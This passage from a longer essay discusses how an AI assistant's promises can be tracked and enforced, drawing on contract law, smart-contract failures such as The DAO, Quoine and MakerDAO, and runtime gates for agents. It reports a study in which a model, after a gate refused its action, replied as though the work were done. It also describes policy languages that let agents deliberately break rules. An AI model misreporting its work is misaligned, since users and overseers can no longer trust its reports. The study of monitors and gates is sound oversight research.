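Older models were much less consistent in other tests. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". Most were small open-weight models, and the strongest was GPT-4. Only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same judgment for all nine phrasings.

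That figure comes from a harsh test, because some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as one that asks whether they disagree that someone is not covered. In 68 disputes, GPT-4 gave the same judgment for at least eight of the nine phrasings. With the most favorable phrasing, its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint, and her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored paying her, but only 17% of people did.

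Newer models did better than lawyers and judges on a related task. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause of each of three real contracts from readers, described a dispute that the clause would decide, and asked them to choose the outcome from four options. Ordinary readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models 88%. The models scored 87% on another 119 contracts, most of them too recent for the models with known cutoffs to have seen in training.

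The models relied partly on what contracts usually contain. They were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, and 60% when it didn't. A model might therefore be good at predicting what people generally want from a quiet meeting room, but worse at predicting what Dana needs for her interview. The test also had a correct answer because the parties had written one, whereas there is no hidden clause to recover for a question about a noise-cancelling room that nobody considered.

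Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners (2026)*, three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. All the graders agreed when the grading rules determined the mark, but when the rules didn't settle it, two examiners read them one way and the third read them another. Both readings made sense. Twenty-two of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading, so someone who consulted only the models would hardly have known that the minority reading existed.

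*When Agreement Hides Disagreement (2026)* finds a related problem in how researchers evaluate model judges. Combining several people's ratings into one label often makes a model appear to match or surpass human raters, even though those raters disagreed about the answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's choice of a single meaning where several are legitimate. They worry about who gains the authority to settle what words mean, because a company that trains a model, unlike a court, doesn't have to give reasons or hear appeals. They think making models agree doesn't solve the problem and may make a contested choice look like a fact. They accept some such choices, since a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. If the assistant picks a reading of "quiet" to start searching, it does little harm as long as Dana can see and change that reading.

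### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

Definitions are the easiest device to use when the parties can foresee the problem. The assistant could ask Dana on Monday whether "quiet" means quiet enough to talk or quiet enough to record. A definition can't cover every case, but this one would have ruled out room 4 if anyone had known about the training session.

**Asking the creditor** works well when she is available. If Dana accepts a doubtful room, that settles the matter, because she could have released the assistant from its promise anyway. If she rejects it, her decision should be open to review, because a rejection doesn't prove that the assistant broke its promise. If it did, the promise would become "a room that Dana accepts", and she could put the assistant in breach by rejecting every room in the building.

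The parties can name an arbitrator, like the committee that rules on credit events, so that neither judges its own case. For a single meeting room, an arbitrator would probably cost more than the room, but the office manager could decide informally. The parties should agree on who decides before either knows which ruling it will want.

A language model is cheap and fast enough to judge small disputes. Arbel and Hoffman suggest "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name the model, its version and the instructions it will receive. Otherwise, either side could try different prompts until one gave the answer that side wanted. For court cases, Arbel and Hoffman prefer to treat a model's output as evidence that both sides can challenge and a human judge weighs.

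Using several models helps less than it seems to. In Arbel and Hoffman's study, all six models got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. The parties also need a rule for ties. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority, the six models together gave no answer for 8 of the 119 contracts.

The ledger needs a state for entries awaiting a decision, whoever makes it. In the earlier table, "discharged" is final, but Dana may not notice the noise until she walks in. The table below adds a "disputed" state and gives her a day to reopen the entry.

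| State now | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| active | The program can't tell whether the booked room is quiet | disputed |
| discharged | Dana objects within a day of the meeting | disputed |
| disputed | The judge finds the room quiet | discharged |
| disputed | The judge finds it noisy before Friday at ten | active |
| disputed | The judge finds it noisy after Friday at ten | violated |
| disputed | Dana accepts the room anyway | released |
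| disputed | The judge's time runs out | the outcome the parties agreed in advance |

A disputed entry should include the question, the evidence, the judge's name, a deadline for the answer, and an instruction for what to do in the meantime. Without that instruction, an assistant could avoid a hard promise by disputing it and waiting. In Dana's case, the assistant should be told to keep its booking for room 4 and go on looking for a better room, because a ruling on Friday afternoon would come too late to help.

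### Does open texture defeat the ledger?

A skeptic could argue that none of this makes formal tracking work. A state machine has a next state for each event, but if "quiet" has no fixed boundary, nobody can say which event has happened. Most ordinary words have some open texture, so the skeptic would conclude that the machine only appears precise.

A vague term like "quiet" doesn't stop a state machine from tracking a promise, because the machine doesn't have to answer every question itself. It only has to handle findings that the room is quiet, that it isn't, or that the question is open. The transitions out of the "disputed" state are as exact as any others because they depend on who gave a ruling and when, not on what "quiet" means. Similarly, a court case can have a filing date, a judge and a status long before anyone knows how it will end.

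A better version of the objection is that the line between clear and open cases is itself unclear. Fuller's truck looked like a clear case until he mentioned the pedestal, and room 4 passed every test. If a program alone decided when to open a dispute, it would miss these cases, so Dana needs the power to object, and the entry should record her reason for wanting quiet as well as the word "quiet".

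The judge's role may also need interpretation. If someone postpones the meeting while Dana is on her way there, it may be unclear whether her day for objecting starts from the old time or the new one. Every procedure raises such questions, but they are narrower than the original question and come up less often.

The ledger is then more useful when fewer entries are disputed. Most people would agree about whether a payment arrived or a message went out before noon, so a program can usually close those entries without help. If the assistant makes promises like "be tactful with the client", almost every entry would need a judge, and the ledger could do little more than remind someone to ask one.

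## Smart contracts and changed circumstances

The ledger only records the promise to Dana, so the promise can stay open while a judge considers whether room 4 is quiet. A smart contract also carries out the agreement. It doesn't wait for a judge unless someone has programmed it to, even when something has happened that none of the parties expected.

### Taking discretion out of a contract

Most smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check against one another. Someone puts the program on the blockchain, and the parties send it digital money. When a party sends an instruction, such as a request to withdraw, all the computers run the same code on the same data. If the conditions in the code hold, the money moves. Once the program is on the blockchain, the programmer usually can't edit it unless they built in a way to do so.

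*Contracts Ex Machina* (Werbach and Cornell, 2017) compares a smart contract with buying an e-book from Amazon. A customer who pays Amazon by card can still dispute the charge, and if Amazon's software sends the wrong book, the contract prevails over what the software did. In a smart contract, the money has already changed hands and the code is the agreement. Ordinary contract law discourages breach with the threat of a lawsuit, whereas a smart contract makes breach practically impossible.

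*Transactional Scripts* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) describes enthusiasts' argument that smart contracts would make negotiation, monitoring and performance cheaper, and that the parties would not have to trust each other or the courts. Automatic execution protects the seller because the buyer can't decide not to pay. But it also removes the choice that lets a buyer or seller stop when the result would be absurd.

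### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. People bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016. Holders who disagreed with the majority could use a "split" function to move their share into a new fund, called a child DAO.

Leaving out some detail, the function worked in this order:

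1. Look up how many tokens the holder has.
2. Pay out the holder's share.
3. Set the holder's token balance to zero.

An attacker used a program as the token holder. When this program received the payment in step 2, it called the split function again, before the first call had reached step 3. The balance still showed the original tokens, so the fund paid again. With a share of 100 ether and 30 such calls, the attacker would collect 3,000 ether. Ethereum's creator called this a "recursive calling vulnerability" on June 17, while the attacker was still draining the fund (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether in total, then worth roughly $60 million.

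Fortune (2016) quoted an open letter supposedly from the attacker. The writer said they had studied the code, found that splitting "is rewarded with additional ether", and "rightfully claimed" the money. Gerard, in *The DAO*, thinks the letter was probably a joke, but its argument was awkward for the fund because, according to Varma (2017), The DAO had repeatedly told investors that its code took precedence over every English description of it.

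The missing term was that an investor could withdraw each share only once. Every investor presumably assumed this, and a court reading an ordinary contract could have inferred it from the word "share". Cohney and Hoffman argue that courts should treat smart contracts similarly, by reading the code together with the statements and disclosures around it. The DAO's terms tried to rule out this approach.

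The people who ran Ethereum had time to repair the result only because an unrelated rule kept money in a new child DAO for about 27 days. Buterin first backed a software change that would have frozen the ether, but developers dropped it after researchers found it would expose the network to a different attack. On July 20 most of the network adopted a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules that moved the ether to a program from which investors could withdraw it. Some users refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

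An investor who lost $500 to a similar bug could hardly expect the same repair. According to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), all of Ethereum was worth only about $1.5 billion at the time of the DAO attack, so the attacker held enough to destabilize it. The repair depended on a political decision about one very large loss, and nobody could have predicted that decision from the contract.

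### Quoine v. B2C2, 2020

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it, making about 98% of the standing offers that customers traded against. Its software copied prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the software, which then stopped making new offers. Someone had also switched off the error message that would have revealed the problem.

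By April 19 few offers were left. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's program wrongly calculated that they might not be able to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. With normal offers gone, that price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12. The exchange's program hadn't checked whether the customers could pay, and one of them had only about 13.5 bitcoin.

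Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that this warning had not become part of the agreement, so Quoine had no express right to cancel such trades. The court also refused to imply one.

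Quoine's other main argument was mistake, which lets a court set aside a contract if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other knew it. But no person on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from the time the software was written until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether the software was meant to exploit that.

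The majority found that it wasn't. Boonen had added the fallback mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and hadn't thought in detail about how anyone might accept it. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not the terms of the trades. The court ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its contract.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. This was easy to answer because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought that nobody using one accepts every result of an obvious malfunction.

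The majority's rule makes trades more predictable and lets later buyers of the same currency rely on them. That matters because B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance's rule would protect those buyers too, since a judge could refuse to undo a trade when doing so would harm them. His rule also seems fairer where, as here, both parties see the error within hours.

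It would also suit AI agents better. The majority's test relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers systems without that property. If Dana's assistant accepts a price of $4,000 for a room that normally costs $40, no programmer chose that figure, and what the developers were thinking may not explain it, but anyone who reads the booking can still see that something went wrong.

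Quoine reversed the trades itself, and the court held it liable for doing so. The trial judge had already declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that this would cause great hardship, so B2C2 had to claim damages instead. A court can choose among remedies after the event, which code that simply moves the currency cannot do.

### MakerDAO's zero-price auctions, 2020

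MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum. Borrowers lock up ether and receive Dai, a currency designed to stay close to one US dollar. In 2020, if the value of a borrower's ether fell below 150% of the debt, the system seized the ether and auctioned it for Dai.

Suppose a borrower owed 100 Dai and the value of the ether securing the debt fell to $145. The program would auction ether to raise 113 Dai, which covered the debt and a 13% penalty, and return the leftover ether, worth about $32, to the borrower. This worked as long as several bidders competed.

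On March 12, 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value. So many people tried to trade that the fees for using Ethereum rose sharply. Many bidders' programs offered fees that were too low, so their bids got stuck, while other bidders ran out of Dai. A few bidders who paid higher fees had no competition and won auctions with bids of zero. In the example, the winner would get $145 of ether for nothing. The borrower would keep the 100 Dai but get no ether back, and MakerDAO would have nothing to cover the debt. Bidders took about $8 million of ether this way.

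No rule set a minimum price or stopped an auction that had only one bidder. The designers had relied on competition to keep prices reasonable, and the code had no instructions for auctions without it.

MakerDAO's token holders, who could vote to change the system, fixed the part that threatened it. They lengthened the bidding period from ten minutes to six hours, and the system sold new tokens to raise about 5.3 million Dai for the shortfall, which diluted existing holders' stakes. In 2021 they replaced the auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls. But in September 2020 they had voted against compensating the borrowers, who had lost the ether and did not have the power to repair the system themselves.

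### Later cases about code that ran as written

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending platform run by smart contracts. He bought enough of Mango's token to push its price up sharply, then used the inflated value of a related investment to borrow almost everything the platform had. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but in May 2025 a federal judge in New York threw out the convictions.

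The judge threw out the wire fraud conviction after finding too little evidence that Eisenberg had lied to Mango. The platform lent automatically, and it had no terms that forbade what Eisenberg did or required borrowers to intend to repay. The judge threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

A second prosecution ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury couldn't agree. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had been charged with taking about $25 million in 12 seconds by tricking automated traders on Ethereum.

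The Eisenberg ruling helps people who exploit platforms with no written rules, but it doesn't establish that whatever code allows is lawful. It concerned whether prosecutors had proved a lie, not whether a lender could recover the money under contract law. DiMatteo and Poncibó, in *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies*, conclude that contract law still applies to smart contracts and that later claims in court or arbitration remain likely. The practical lesson for platforms is to write down what users may not do, even if the code allows it.

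### What the law does when circumstances change

In these cases the code was defective, or at least incomplete, from the beginning. An agreement can also be sensible when the parties make it and stop making sense later. Legal systems have several ways to deal with this.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | An outside event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed | The contract ends automatically |
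| Force majeure | An event occurs that the contract lists, such as war or flood | The clause usually suspends the duty, and sometimes ends it |
| Hardship | Performance is still possible but has become far more burdensome | The parties renegotiate, and in some countries a court can change the terms |
| Waiver | The creditor chooses not to insist on something | The duty continues, but the creditor excuses the lapse |
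| Renegotiation | Both parties agree to a change | New terms replace the old ones |

English courts apply the doctrine of frustration narrowly. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to finish 78 houses in eight months but took 22 months, mostly because there weren't enough workers. The builder still had to accept the agreed price, because the work had become slower and more expensive but was the same kind of work. French law has been more generous since 2016. It lets a party request renegotiation after an unforeseeable change, and if that fails, a judge can revise or end the contract.

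Two cases about King Edward VII's coronation in 1902 come closest to Dana's situation. In *Krell v Henry*, Henry had hired rooms in London for two days to watch the processions, which officials postponed when the king fell ill. The written agreement didn't mention the processions, and Henry could still have used the rooms. But the court excused him from paying the balance, because both sides knew he had hired them for the view. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat v Hutton*, Hutton had hired a boat to see the king review the fleet and to cruise around it. Officials cancelled the review because of the king's illness, but Hutton could still have cruised around the fleet, so he had to pay.

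Suppose that on Wednesday a client moves Dana's Friday meeting online. The assistant sees the new video link in the calendar, but Dana hasn't told it to stop looking for a room. If she wanted a room only so that everyone could sit together, the case resembles *Krell*, and the promise no longer serves its purpose. If she works in a noisy open office and needs somewhere to take the call, it resembles *Herne Bay*, and she may want the room as much as before. The calendar doesn't show which of these is true.

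### Do promises carry unstated conditions?

One old answer is that every promise is conditional on things staying much the same. Seneca wrote in *On Benefits* that he was bound to keep his word only if everything was as it had been when he promised. Someone who promises to come to dinner doesn't add "unless my child falls ill", but nobody would call staying at home with a sick child a broken promise.

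Henry Sidgwick observed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a promise becomes much less definite if it binds only while circumstances remain materially the same. Something always changes, and the promiser can usually argue that the change matters. The condition has to be narrower, perhaps covering only changes that both parties would have accepted as an excuse if someone had raised them at the start.

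On W. D. Ross's account in *The Right and the Good* (1930), the sick child creates a stronger duty that overrides the promise without removing it, so the promise needs no hidden exception. This explains why the absent guest should call the host, apologize and perhaps make up for it later. If the promise had included an exception, the guest would have nothing to make up for.

Ross's account works better when the debtor has a reason to break the promise but the creditor still wants it kept. The idea of an unstated condition is more convincing when the promise no longer serves a purpose for the creditor, as when Dana no longer needs any room. She loses nothing if the assistant doesn't book one, so it owes her no apology.

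Judges have had a similar argument about frustration. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before a series of concerts, and the court excused both parties, holding that their contract contained an implied condition that the hall would still exist. In *Davis Contractors*, Lord Radcliffe objected that the parties can't have agreed on something neither of them foresaw, and thought the court was deciding what was fair. If Radcliffe was right, a program can't find the condition by searching the contract or the messages around it, because the condition doesn't exist until someone decides on it.

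On these two accounts, a ledger would mark the promise "expired" if an unstated condition had failed, but "violated", with a note of the excuse, if the promise had been overridden. The doctrine of frustration matters most when the parties disagree or can't reach each other. Here the assistant can ask Dana instead of choosing the state itself.

Until Dana answers, the assistant could put the entry into a suspended state and take only steps it can undo. It might book a room with free cancellation until eight on Friday morning and ask, "Do you still need a quiet room now that the meeting is online?" If she hasn't replied by then, it should probably keep the room, because she never released the assistant from its promise and an unused room is a smaller loss than an important call taken in a noisy office. If the fee were $500, cancelling might be the better default, so Dana should be able to set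 a limit in advance.

Waivers need similar care. If the assistant sends a warning at 12:30 instead of noon and Dana replies "No problem", she has excused that delay. The ledger should record the waiver without changing the deadline for future warnings.

### Why people leave gaps on purpose

Sklaroff (2017) argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that drafting smart contracts to cover changed circumstances would often cost too much, because the parties have to research, predict and negotiate over events that may never happen. The more uncertain the future is, the more this costs and the more likely their predictions are to be wrong.

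Sklaroff gives the example of a company hiring a sales agent. The contract can't list everything the agent should do, and "sell the product" demands too much of someone who can't control the customers. The parties may therefore prefer a standard such as "commercially reasonable efforts". They risk a court dispute over what was reasonable, but they can limit that risk by naming the industry or practices a court should use for comparison.

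Parties also benefit from not enforcing every term they wrote. A supplier may let a regular customer pay a week late because the relationship is worth more than the late fee. Sklaroff argues that the enforceable document and the option not to enforce it are both valuable. The document makes the parties' duties clear, and ignoring a small breach avoids a lawsuit that could end the relationship.

A defender of smart contracts could reply that the supplier can always refund an automatic late fee, which works for a single payment. Forgiveness is harder if the missed payment has also cancelled the next delivery and transferred the customer's deposit to someone else, because several people must then reverse what the program did. Without the program, the supplier could have forgiven the missed payment by doing nothing.

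*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. It compares the objective that designers give an AI system to a contract, since neither can cover every situation. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even though the employment contract doesn't mention it, because law and social norms fill the gap. A robot that maximizes only the stated reward would knock the vase over.

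They conclude that AI systems need a way to draw on the same outside norms. Language models have made this more realistic than it was in 2018, although the models in Arbel and Hoffman's test did worse at filling gaps when the parties had chosen something unusual. The analogy also leaves out that a human worker who fills a gap badly can be fired or sued.

### Letting someone step in

Programmers have responded to cases like The DAO by writing smart contracts that let people intervene. Clack points out that a smart contract doesn't need a complete answer for every event its parties contemplate, because it can be programmed to pause and ask one or both of them. Other additions let people change the code or bring in outside facts and judgments.

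| Addition | Who gains discretion | Possible use in the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pause function | Whoever can trigger it | Stopping withdrawals from The DAO during the attack |
| Upgradeable code | Whoever holds the key to the upgrade | Correcting the order of steps in the split function |
| Amendment clause | Whoever can propose and approve changes | Adding a valid right for Quoine to cancel abnormal trades |
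| Oracle, which supplies outside facts | Whoever chooses and runs the source | Rejecting bids far below the market price of ether |
| Arbitration | The arbitrator | Deciding whether B2C2 could keep the bitcoin |

All of these still require trusting someone. A pause would have stopped MakerDAO from selling ether for nothing, but the price could have kept falling during the pause and left more loans without enough ether behind them. Whoever decides when to pause therefore also decides who bears that risk. Someone also has to choose which exchanges an oracle reads and what it reports if they disagree or stop working.

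Upgrade keys can also serve purposes that users didn't expect. In February 2022, thieves took 120,000 ether from Wormhole, a service that moves currency between blockchains, and later placed some of it in contracts run through a service called Oasis. A year later, the High Court in London ordered Oasis to help recover it, and Oasis's operators upgraded the contracts to take it back. The recovery helped Wormhole's backers, but it also showed other Oasis users that the operators could move their money.

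An amendment clause doesn't guarantee that a particular change is valid, either. Quoine's terms let the company change them at any time without notice, but the court still held that the warning about aberrant prices wasn't part of the agreement.

Programmers can still guarantee limits on each person's discretion. Werbach and Cornell describe a sale in which the money moves only if two of three people sign: the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. The buyer and seller need the arbitrator only if they disagree, and the arbitrator can then choose between them but can't take the money alone. Similarly, a programmer could limit any pause to two days, or make every upgrade wait a week so that users who dislike it can leave first.

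Tight limits on changes also slow down urgent fixes. A week's delay protects users from a dishonest upgrade, but it also gives an attacker a week to exploit a known bug. MakerDAO had a waiting period for changes in March 2020, and its token holders afterwards created a switch that could halt auctions without the wait. This allowed a faster response but removed some protection against token holders misusing their power.

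Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, calls a smart contract strong if it would be very hard to revoke or change, and weak if it wouldn't. Each addition in the table moves a contract toward the weak end. Parties to a simple exchange of two digital currencies may reasonably prefer a strong contract, since little can change between the promise and the payment. But an assistant's promises usually depend on someone's plans for later in the week, so if nobody could suspend or amend the record, the assistant would often be bound to do something its user no longer wanted.

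## Binding the agent to the record

A ledger, unlike a smart contract, affects what the assistant does only if something connects the two. The simplest way is to put the open entries in the model's prompt, where they can influence its next action. A designer can build a gate, a program outside the model that checks each proposed action against the ledger and allows or blocks it. Or someone can compare the ledger with what happened and impose a sanction, such as a refund, for a breach.

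| Where the record applies | The assistant tries to book a noisy room | The assistant never looks for a room |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model may notice the word "quiet" and pick another room | The model may notice the open promise, if it runs at all |
| Gate | The gate blocks the booking, if the ledger lists the room as noisy | The gate has nothing to block |
| Sanction | Dana gets compensation after a bad meeting | Dana gets compensation after the deadline |

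In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared prompts with a gate. They gave a model a project plan, such as a purchase in ten steps. A scripted user then asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each step once, and only after the steps it depended on. A run succeeded only if the agent made no mistakes in 44 turns. The table shows the success rates for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model.

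| What the agent received | No reasoning before each reply | Reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for each request, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instructions, with a gate | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the model often repeated a step that the checklist it was given showed as done. With reasoning, it did much better when given only the conversation, and the differences between neighboring rows could be due to chance.

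The test also favored the gate because the user asked for each step when it was due, whereas Dana won't ask her assistant every day whether it has booked the room. A script that remembered nothing and tried to carry out every request succeeded 99% of the time behind the gate.

An agent can also mislead people if it doesn't learn in time that the gate refused its action. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused a smaller model's action, the model's reply read as though it had done the work. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases.

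A sanction can penalize an omission, but someone has to bear the penalty. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) that the law doesn't generally treat AI agents as persons who answer for a breach. Giving an agent legal duties also wouldn't by itself give it a reason to care about breaking them. A person or company therefore has to bear the penalty, as Air Canada did for its chatbot, and a company that pays for breaches has a reason to invest in better prompts and gates. But a refund won't bring the guest back if Dana loses a recorded interview because she had no room.

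### Why a gate can't make the assistant book

The limit on gates comes from a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a rule as the set of runs that comply with it.

- **Safety:** if a run breaks the rule, it does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
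- **Liveness:** however the run has gone so far, it can still continue in a way that complies.

Let P be the rule, σ a whole run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite beginning and β any continuation. P is a safety rule if for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β. P is a liveness rule if for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

"Never book a noisy room" is a safety rule, because the assistant breaks it the moment a noisy booking goes through. "Book a quiet room at some point" is a liveness rule. Even a year without a booking in the log doesn't break it, since the next event could be the booking. A promise to act that has no deadline can therefore never reach the state "violated".

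Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule combines a safety rule with a liveness rule. Take any rule P, and let S be the smallest safety rule that allows every run P allows. Let L allow every run except those that S allows and P forbids. A run satisfies both S and L exactly when it satisfies P. L must be a liveness rule, because if L allowed no continuation of some beginning, S would allow all its continuations and P would forbid them all. Removing those continuations from S would leave a smaller safety rule that still allowed every run P allows, which contradicts the choice of S.

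For example, "book a quiet room, and book no other room before it" requires the agent to book a quiet room eventually and to book no other room first. A gate can enforce only the second requirement.

Schneider explained why in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can't base its decision on what the program will do later, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite time. It can therefore enforce only safety rules. Blocking too much never breaks a safety rule, so a gate that blocked every action would satisfy a rule against noisy bookings, even though it would also prevent quiet ones.

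One of Schneider's examples resembles a promise. Once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this, but the seller can comply by stopping altogether. A gate could similarly block everything Dana's assistant tries to do after a failed search, except sending the message telling her about it. An assistant with other work to do would have to send the message first, but one that had stopped running would send nothing.

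Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule, because any breach then happens at a definite moment. A gate still can't prevent the breach, because nobody can stop time from passing. Schneider noted this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. In the paper's examples, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. If a rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request, the monitor can only detect a breach, because the passage of time is what breaks the rule.

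| Rule for Dana's assistant | Kind | What breaks it | Can a gate prevent the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never book a noisy room | Safety | A booking | Yes |
| Don't read the calendar after Dana withdraws consent | Safety | A read | Yes |
| Book a quiet room at some point | Liveness | No single event | No |
| Book a quiet room by ten on Friday | Safety | The clock reaching ten | No |

The word "obligation" can hide this difference. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five "obligations", but an agent can meet all of them by doing nothing, because each one only requires approval or consent before some kind of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment.

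Basin and colleagues mention more powerful monitors that can insert actions. For example, if the ledger showed no booking at 11:55 on Thursday, a scheduler could send Dana a standard warning. Booking a room automatically is harder, because the program would have to choose one. That is the assistant's job, and the program could make the same mistakes. It would also fail if every quiet room was taken.

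A combination of a scheduler and a gate would probably serve Dana best. The scheduler could start the assistant early enough and show it the open promise, while the gate checked its bookings and calendar reads. If the deadline was close and the ledger still showed no room, the scheduler could alert her.

### A gate that also issues duties

AgenticRei is a gate that also tracks duties. Joshi, Finin and colleagues based it on the policy language Rei and published it in June 2026 in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*.

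The gate intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent, and reduces each to an actor, an action and a resource. Dana's booking would become (assistant, book, room 4). The gate doesn't have to interpret the model's prose, because it works from the structured call that the tool is about to receive. It also collects any credentials sent with the request and discards those from issuers that aren't trusted under the policy.

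A policy engine then applies the rules, without involving the model, and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", which covers any action that no rule permits. Errors and timeouts also lead to a denial. The agent therefore needs what von Wright called strong permission, not just the absence of a prohibition. The gate then runs the action or returns a message explaining the violation.

A permission can come with a duty. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must notify the chief information security officer. When the gate permits the installation, it registers this duty with a deadline and adds a reminder to the result the agent receives. If the agent hasn't fulfilled the duty by the deadline, the system triggers an escalation, which a designer could use to alert a person.

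In another example, a payments agent is forbidden to make a high-value payment on its own, but a second rule permits the payment if the treasury has approved it. A separate, named statement in the policy gives the permission priority over the prohibition, so an auditor can later find out why the payment went through. An approved payment also creates a duty to file a report with a US government agency within 15 days. A waiver, called a dispensation in Rei, removes that duty if the other party is exempt.

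The policy's author writes this kind of waiver in advance for a whole class of cases, so it isn't a release by the creditor. A ledger like Dana's would also need an event for a release by Dana herself.

Rules can also cover whole categories. If a policy bans reading health information, and treatment plans are defined as a kind of health information, the ban covers them without a new rule. Dana could use a rule like this to keep the assistant from reading her medical appointments, as long as they are labeled as health information.

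In preliminary measurements on a single machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including any lookup of duties, which is fast enough to check every action. But the prototype only simulated credential checks, by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list instead of verifying a digital signature. Joshi and colleagues were also still connecting the prototype to agent software in commercial use. They support their claims about the policy language with worked examples, and they haven't tested whether agents perform their assigned duties.

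As the theory predicts, AgenticRei can guarantee that it issues a duty but can only monitor whether the agent performs it. Joshi and colleagues leave open what should count as proof of performance, but suggest a signed receipt from the person or system the agent had to notify. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a similar ledger whose entries are pending, active, verified or waived. An entry becomes verified only when the system accepts evidence or a valid result for it.

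Some designers may want an agent to be able to break a rule. Joshi and colleagues cite AOPL-P, a policy language with penalties that an agent can weigh against its goal when it plans. In high-stakes situations, the agent may deliberately choose a plan that breaks a policy. This approach works only if the designer sets the penalties well.

### A proof with every action

Rules about individual actions can be awkward when their combined effect is what matters. A family that sets a travel budget cares about the total and may not want a separate limit for each booking. Ciliberto and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, lets the parties state what must remain true. The agent must then prove that each action keeps it true.

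In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- It sends the passport only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a goal, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The family puts €300 in escrow with a third party, the "Airlock", which holds the money until the work is done. The Airlock is a program that also holds the passport and runs every action the agent requests. If the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the money.

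No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so when the parties sign, they appoint an expert, in this case a particular language model with a fixed prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its rating counts as the truth under the contract. The Airlock stores each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again with the same evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a 7.

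With each request, the agent has to supply a proof written in a formal language. Leaving out delays, the statement it has to prove is:

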